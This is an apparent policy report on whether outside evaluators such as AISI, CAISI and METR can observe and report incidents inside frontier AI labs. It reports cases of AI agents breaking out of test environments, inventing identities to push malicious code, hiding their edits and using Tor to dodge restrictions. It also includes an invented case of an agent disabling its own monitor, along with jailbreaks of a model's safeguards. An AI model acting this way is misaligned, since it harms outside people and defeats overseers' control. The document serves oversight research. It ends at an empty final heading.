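# Outside evaluators inside frontier AI labs: what they see, what they may say, and whether they can report incidents

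## Who the outside evaluators are and what a report from them would require

Outside evaluators are organisations outside frontier AI labs that test the labs' models or review their safety practices. Frontier labs, also called developers, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Evaluators can be government bodies, nonprofits or businesses. Labs let them try models before release and, in 2026, began to let a few of them read internal records and work in the labs' offices. Almost nobody else outside a lab has that much access, so evaluators are the natural candidates to report incidents inside one.

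An incident is an event in which a model acts against its developer's intent, or a safeguard fails, with actual or possible harm. Many incidents happen out of public view, while the lab is training a model, testing it, or using it for its own coding and research. That last activity, called internal deployment, often starts weeks or months before release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules concentrate on systems that outside customers use, where outsiders can see more.

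News of an internal incident normally comes from the developer, if at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, which had detected it, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's machines, there would have been no outside victim to detect the incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think that state incident-reporting laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even this attack. They add that as long as disclosure stays almost entirely voluntary, a company that shares details invites more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. This can distort the record even when everyone acts in good faith, because whoever writes the only account of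 an incident chooses which details to include.

### How outside testing began

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for faults in it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), these experts worked with early versions of the model. In a pre-deployment test, which happens before the public can use a model, evaluators usually get a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in the model's training. This checkpoint may differ a good deal from the one the lab releases.

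OpenAI described GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, which had further training to make it helpful and harmless. Testing a version like GPT-4-early is safeguards-off testing. The evaluator uses a version that the lab has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, or the lab switches off the classifiers (separate programs that block such requests). This is meant to show what the model can do if somebody gets past the safeguards, which a test of the finished product could easily understate. A safeguards-off test can also cause an incident itself. OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers for the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

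OpenAI brought in outside groups including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. ARC assessed whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. ARC reached this conclusion without being able to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) or test the version that OpenAI released, which could take in longer inputs and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged both limits and said that a reliable judgment of the released model would need more experiments.

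Governments became involved in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety, although ARC had already tested GPT-4 at OpenAI's invitation and on OpenAI's terms. He announced that Britain and the United States would each set up a public institute to test the most advanced models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit, records an agreement among ten countries, the European Union and the main AI companies that governments would take a growing role in seeing that external evaluations happen before and after release. Governments would also plan to share the results with each other where they could do so safely. The statement does not require labs to hand over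 models or institutes to tell anyone about incidents.

### Three kinds of evaluator

The main examples of a government institute are Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and CAISI has run pre-deployment tests and signed voluntary testing agreements with developers, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI made with Google's support. What an institute learns has, in one sense, already reached the state, but the officials who learn it may not have the power to act on it.

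Some outside evaluators are commercial contractors that sell evaluation as a service. The main example is Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity tests. Irregular has also published a white paper with Anthropic on hardware that keeps data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) hidden while the model runs. Close working ties like these bring expertise, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that any evaluator who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to soften the findings.

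Nonprofit evaluators also depend on the labs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mostly measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Refusing money removes one way for a lab to put pressure on METR, but the lab can still decline to invite it back, which is a stronger form of pressure. Of the fifteen model evaluation reports that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve were partnerships with developers, and the three without company involvement all cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Brundage and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*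 that outside access to frontier systems in general still depends on the developer's discretion.

After some public confusion, METR stated that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, the Anthropic model it had also tested in 2023. It described this early work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform a decision about release. It had also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs. Four companies later gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* than it had in earlier engagements.

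### What it takes to pass an incident on

A reporting channel lets an authority or the public learn of an incident even if the developer chooses not to disclose it. The 2023 arrangement plainly was not one, and METR's reasons cover much of what one would need. An evaluator can serve as a reporting channel only if it can see the incident, recognises it as an incident, has permission to tell somebody outside the lab, and has somebody to tell who can act.

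An evaluator can have deep access to a model and still be unable to see incidents. Hurel and colleagues describe a scale that runs from black-box access, where the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, through grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings, to white-box access, which includes the weights. Even an evaluator with full access to the weights could not learn from them what an agent did to a company server. That requires logs and internal documents, which are part of what Brundage and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Most outside tests have not included them. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators have typically worked on checkpoints through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model over the internet.

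One possible remedy is to agree that a serious incident will trigger an outside review. But Charnock and colleagues point out that many such triggers are visible only inside the developer. The evaluator would still have to wait for the developer to disclose the incident.

An evaluator can have the records and still miss what is in them. An agent that took a clumsy shortcut can leave much the same trace as one that set out to evade a control. Arnold and Llerena reviewed the public facts of the Hugging Face attack and thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, or might just have used every available means to solve the task. The engineers who run a system often know which oddities are routine but may never have written it down, so Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to interview staff as well as read documents. Employees may say less, however, when an evaluator is in the room. A fixed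 end date also gives an evaluator a reason to finish the planned tests rather than investigate a strange finding, and an evaluator who came to measure a model's knowledge of biology is not looking for incidents.

Evaluators would also need permission to report what they saw. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows how strict confidentiality is in practice. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model produces. Staff may not comment on a lab on the basis of non-public information, and they practice handling awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's list of easy mistakes includes confirming that it does *not* have access to something, because outsiders can work out the rest from a denial. Under rules like these, a researcher who came across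 an incident could not freely discuss it with a colleague on another project, let alone a journalist.

There are decent reasons for this. A careless report could expose a weakness that the lab has not yet fixed, and a lab that fears embarrassment may let evaluators see less or keep them out altogether. Many possible arrangements give the lab a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from a report before publication. A narrow right lets the lab remove trade secrets and security details. If the right is broad, or if an exit clause lets the lab block publication, the public may learn only that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues favour narrow redaction, with the evaluator stating whether the cuts affect its conclusions. They also want the agreement to preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluator's staff have in law.

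A report also needs a recipient. The arrangements Charnock and colleagues consider range from no formal procedure, to reporting to a senior employee responsible for safety and then the board, to taking particularly serious or unresolved findings to a government body. The safety employee or the board may well fix the problem, but a concern that goes no further stays inside the company. Reporting to government avoids this, though Charnock and colleagues expect it to be hard to arrange while hosting evaluators is voluntary, because the prospect might deter developers. Arnold and Llerena also warn that giving information to a state agency with limited authority brings most of the drawbacks of reporting and few of the benefits. The alternative is publication, which can help a lot. Once the basic facts about the Hugging Face attack were public, outside researchers asked many of the best questions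 about it, although they could not compel OpenAI to answer.

These conditions can also conflict. A lab that forbids evaluators to take copies offsite may be willing to give them very broad access on its premises, so the evaluators with the broadest access may also face the tightest limits on what they can take away.

An invented case shows how easily an incident can go unreported. A lab has an AI agent running training jobs overnight. A monitoring program keeps pausing one of the jobs, so the agent edits a settings file to stop the program from monitoring it. Four days later an engineer finds the edit, restores the file and writes two lines in an internal ticket. An outside evaluator is testing the same model that week. If she has only API access, she sees a well-behaved checkpoint but not the ticket, so she doesn't learn of the edit. If she can read the tickets, she may still overlook one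 that says "monitor settings fixed" among three hundred others. Even if she notices it, talks to the engineer and realises that the agent switched off its own supervision, her contract may treat tickets as confidential and give the lab the final say over her text, in which case her report will leave out the incident. If the contract does let her write to a government office, she needs one where somebody understands the ticket and can demand the rest of the logs from the lab. Otherwise nobody acts on her message, and the agent keeps running jobs.

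## The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI is close to the centre of government. According to its website, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Adam Beaumont, then its interim director, used to be chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

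An AISI researcher who found a ticket like the one in the invented case could take it to officials who would understand it, but could not make the lab hand over the rest of the logs, because labs work with AISI voluntarily. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all giving AISI their recent core models before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Less than two months later, Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not seen.

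### What a test involves

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2024, lists what AISI needs from a lab. AISI wants both the version of the model that the lab plans to release and a "helpful only" version for testing without safeguards. It needs to be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which ARC could not do with GPT-4. It also wants regular conversations with the lab's own testers about what the model can do, how to get the best performance out of it, which safeguards the lab intends to use and what its internal tests found.

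This is a list of what AISI thinks a good test requires, but a lab can grant less. AISI can switch off the developers' classifiers, at least in cybersecurity.

The time available varies a lot. AISI planned three tiers of testing in 2024, which it described as an ideal it was still working towards:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a written report.
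- If these turn up something worrying, researchers spend another one to two weeks working with the model by hand and looking for new ways to attack it.
- For a big jump in capability, outside experts probe the model for several weeks. This stage can include trials of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

A lab about to release a model may not want to wait several weeks, so AISI designs its experiments and drafts its reports before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model that resembles the one due for release, although it said that how similar the two must be is an open scientific problem. Leung has said she is kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

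Writing the tests in advance makes testing faster and makes it harder to accuse AISI of picking its results afterwards, but it also means that most of the testing time goes to questions chosen beforehand. In 2024 those questions covered misuse (mainly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. These are all properties of a model, so a researcher could answer every question without hearing about an incident.

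Nothing on the 2024 list would let AISI see a training run in progress, a lab's internal incident log or the work that a lab's staff give the model. The closest item is the lab's internal test results, which the lab compiles itself. AISI suggested aiming for a system that tests models throughout their life, including during training if a model overtakes the previous state of the art.

AISI has since moved somewhat closer to the labs' internal operations. Its index of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and a July 2026 project to attack the monitors that frontier companies use internally. These monitors are supposed to catch agents that misbehave inside the lab, so AISI can learn by attacking them what kinds of incident a lab would probably miss. It would still need the lab's records to find out which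 incidents have happened.

### Confidentiality and publication

AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which they expanded in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards and on how society can withstand AI risks. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". These descriptions cover the subjects of the joint work, but not the terms that would show whether AISI could report an incident. AISI does not say in *Early lessons*, or in its later report on an incident in its own tests, whether a lab sees AISI's report before publication, whether the lab has a right to redact it, or whether AISI may warn a third party without asking the lab first.

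AISI can publish unflattering results about named models. In spring 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. Outsiders cannot tell from a published result whether a lab asked for changes or whether AISI agreed to keep other results private.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more open about how it protects secrets. It divides staff into groups with named members, who see only what they need for their work. It gives each main AI company and each pre-deployment test a code name, and handles test material under the government's rules for commercially sensitive information. AISI wants the labs to protect some of its secrets too, including by guaranteeing that they will not log its tests, because a lab that kept the questions could prepare its next model for them. In 2024 AISI was still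 working out how to tell developers about findings that might relate to national security, so labs may not receive some findings in full.

A journalist could try to obtain test records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but several exemptions could apply. Section 41 protects information that someone outside government supplied in confidence. Section 43 covers trade secrets and material whose release would harm commercial interests, and section 24 covers national security, but officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure under both. Section 23 protects information from or about the security agencies, including GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre works closely with AISI.

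Other parts of government can learn much more than the public. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts among those AISI routinely tells about its findings. AISI can therefore pass on a warning privately, though not necessarily to anyone with authority over the lab.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI witnessed a serious incident caused by its own tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), researchers were comparing an old cyber range with a new one. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The researchers tested seven models across the two ranges, in 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and the researchers had switched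 off the developers' cyber classifiers.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people direct messages, some with harmful files attached. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

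The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are not reliable failure rates, because the runs were not independent and the test was faulty. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents built on what it had left online. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The prompt doesn't explain every case, since other agents went out of bounds when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also could not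 establish when the main agent understood that its targets were real.

Nobody at AISI was monitoring the agents' actions as the tests ran, and the misbehaviour went on for up to three days before AISI noticed it. On the morning of 28 July, a general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosted the open-source project. Researchers began reading the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have first learned of the misbehaviour from a maintainer's complaint, or not at all.

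This bears on whether evaluators can recognise incidents. AISI ran these tests on its own systems and could read the transcripts, which is better access than it has to anything that happens inside a lab. It also had some warning, because a week earlier it had published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. An evaluator who spends two weeks with a lab's logs should also expect to miss some incidents.

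Once AISI understood what had happened, it reported the incident quickly. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. eWeek had covered the findings by 6 August, nine days after the alert. AISI published a technical report alongside its summary and named the models responsible. In October it published one post on its security changes and another on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts as well.

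So an evaluator can witness an incident, name the labs whose models were involved and publish within days, but I would not put too much weight on this as a precedent.

 

The incident took place on AISI's own network, and at least one outsider had already spotted the malicious code, so it would have been hard for AISI to keep the incident quiet. If AISI found a similar attack described in a lab's internal test results, disclosing it would mean publishing the lab's information, possibly against the lab's wishes.

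AISI was also writing about its own mistake, so it had the same conflict of interest that a lab has. It was frank about the missing monitoring and the faulty prompts. But it called the agents' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which is generous to itself because a network alarm caught the conduct by chance. An outside review would help. AISI said it intended to have METR do one, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope when the report came out.

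### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, would do something similar in a simulation. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. According to AISI's summary, Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

This comparison is better evidence than the July counts of how the models differ, because AISI designed the test to measure this behaviour. It does not show how often a customer's copy of Astra would attack someone, since a model may behave differently in a setting that seems fake.

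AISI published the result on 28 September, a few weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. AISI says it aims to report to labs before deployment, so OpenAI may have known some of this before its customers did. Pre-deployment testing can help a lab decide whether a model is ready without giving the public any information at the time.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Earlier in 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards for a group of approved partners. AISI had not tested it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's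 *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic's explanation, that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", gave no reason for the decision. A possible reason emerged later in September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

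Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg and that OpenAI declined to comment. The request probably explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, while Mint says only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. The US had already temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. AISI tested Astra before release around the same time, which is compatible with the American policy if US officials had finished with Astra first.

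The British government played down the loss. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed to the Astra test and said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He argued that its relationships still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

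That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to track how capable AI is becoming, since evaluators can learn a lot about rival models from one strong model. It is weaker if the aim is to find problems with a particular model. AISI could not have learned from Astra's results whether Mythos 5.1 was still inclined to do what Mythos 5 had done in July.

The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. He then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Britain lost and regained access within about six weeks, both times because of decisions made in Washington.

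### Whether to make testing compulsory

Narayan had told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. After AISI disclosed its incident, he defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law. eWeek points out that a law would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Mythos 5 could not have contacted a maintainer in the July incident without an internet connection, so legally required tests of the model alone might have missed the behaviour.

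In October Narayan went a little further, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in a speech covered by IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He said the government would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, in connection with a cybersecurity bill then in the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI policy research body, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, the operators of essential services.

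Polo's last point matters most for incidents inside labs, because a hospital can report an agent that breaks into its systems but not one that disables a monitor on a developer's own servers. Compulsory pre-deployment testing would not fill this gap either. It would give Britain a legal claim to see a model like Mythos 5.1, though an American company might then face conflicting instructions from two governments. But AISI would still receive the model without the records of what it had done inside the lab. AISI would get those only if Parliament put a reporting duty on developers or gave AISI the right to inspect their records.

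At the end of November, AISI's directors sent a broader warning to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which AISI posted on its website as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham quoted it to a committee of MPs. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

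The letter is evidence that AISI can get a general concern to the head of government and into public view within a day or so. Burnham responded by setting out principles for an international agreement, including transparency and independent verification of AI development. He hopes the G20 countries will sign the agreement at a summit in November 2027, though he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act.

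## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. At the end of 2026 it was still testing models before release but had stopped publishing its findings.

The Biden administration created the center as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each was a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would access major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK's AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

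The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with the president's preferred term for AI.

### What the agreements provide

In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research with the developers. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests they sometimes don't. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Staff from other parts of government can join an evaluation, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a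 group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security.

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not say how many were public, but only a small minority are. These include joint tests with AISI of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

NIST mentions access only to models, not to the logs or tickets that would record an internal incident. It says the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI "in government", but does not mention telling the public.

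NIST says it renegotiated "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it does not name the companies. MeriTalk identifies the partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which is very likely right. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) interprets the May agreements as a sharp change from a White House policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. NIST presents them as an expansion of existing work, and the government had held testing agreements with two of the leading labs since 2024.

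### What the public could obtain

Neither NIST announcement includes the text of an agreement. Like AISI's descriptions of its own partnerships, the announcements don't specify whether a lab can review or redact the findings, or whether CAISI may warn a third party.

The agreements' legal form is only partly clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding. If so, a lab could stop handing over models without breaking a contract. NIST calls the 2026 documents simply "agreements".

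Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a common type of federal contract, an agency can withhold some results for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them. This applies only to results that would have counted as confidential business information if the company had supplied them. If the 2026 agreements take this form, a lab would have a stronger basis for keeping CAISI's test scores private.

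Journalists can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but at least four of its exemptions could apply:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which could include results from classified testing.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. This includes the secrecy rule for research agreements and a 1959 law that shields the activities of the National Security Agency (NSA).
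- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a company. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information can qualify if its owner normally keeps it private and the government promised to do the same.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, such as draft reports and staff recommendations, though usually not plain facts.

Exemption 4 applies more clearly to a lab's internal documents than to CAISI's own measurements, because CAISI produced the measurements. A lab could still argue that a score would reveal something confidential about its model. Since 2016, an agency has also generally had to show that it can foresee harm from releasing a record in order to withhold it, so a requester who goes to court has some chance of getting part of a report. That could take years, and the model may be obsolete by then.

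CAISI could publish many unclassified findings voluntarily, but in June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to pause its public reports while officials implemented a new executive order on advanced AI. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, it lets the NSA decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", which developers can then voluntarily submit for review before release. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction to CAISI a week after the signing, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the Journal's story and described a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

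In a letter to two senior White House officials on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked about the reported instruction (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The pause has been long for a temporary measure. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

The White House has also kept its testing rules private. On 3 August it said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the framework was still unpublished. If CAISI announced that a model had passed, outsiders would not know what standards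 it had met.

### The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's most forceful response to a reported safeguard failure began with a phone call from a company. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

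Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours between them attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. They were looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, and found no universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had also told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection.

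Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

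The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. That evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it turned the models off for everyone.

The letter raised the fear that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models for cyberattacks, according to the Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic had to work out which report the government had probably seen. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order came after the government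 became aware of Amazon's findings.

People who knew about Amazon's report disagreed over how serious it was. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown the report by Anthropic, also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

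The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved.

These accounts all trace the information about the jailbreak to Amazon, and none shows that CAISI's testing supplied it. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran its tests in response to a White House request. Either way, Amazon's researchers did the testing. CAISI might have raised a similar concern privately, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it did.

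### How the government lifted the restrictions

CAISI does appear in the account of how the restrictions ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

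This verdict on the old safeguards is striking because CAISI's parent department had just forced the model offline over a way to bypass them. The verdict is hard to assess because Anthropic does not say when CAISI reached it, how many attacks CAISI tried or whether any succeeded. CAISI was reportedly under instructions not to publish, so the public learned of its opinion from a single sentence written by the company it had tested.

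The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. Fortune said at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Lutnick's letter that day referred to "significant progress" and to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he told the company on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export either model.

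Anthropic announced four commitments on the same day. It would give government testers expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and would assign technical staff to work with the testers. It would also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

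None of the published statements makes early access a formal condition for lifting the controls. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had already given the government access to models for nearly two years. Still, a company that has just lost its two best models for 18 days has a strong reason to offer more access. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

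The new commitments would help CAISI learn about some kinds of incident. Anthropic has promised to tell the government if a customer finds another serious way around Fable's safeguards. The promise does not clearly cover an agent that switches off a monitor on Anthropic's own servers, because in that case nobody would have jailbroken or misused the model.

### Telling officials and telling the public

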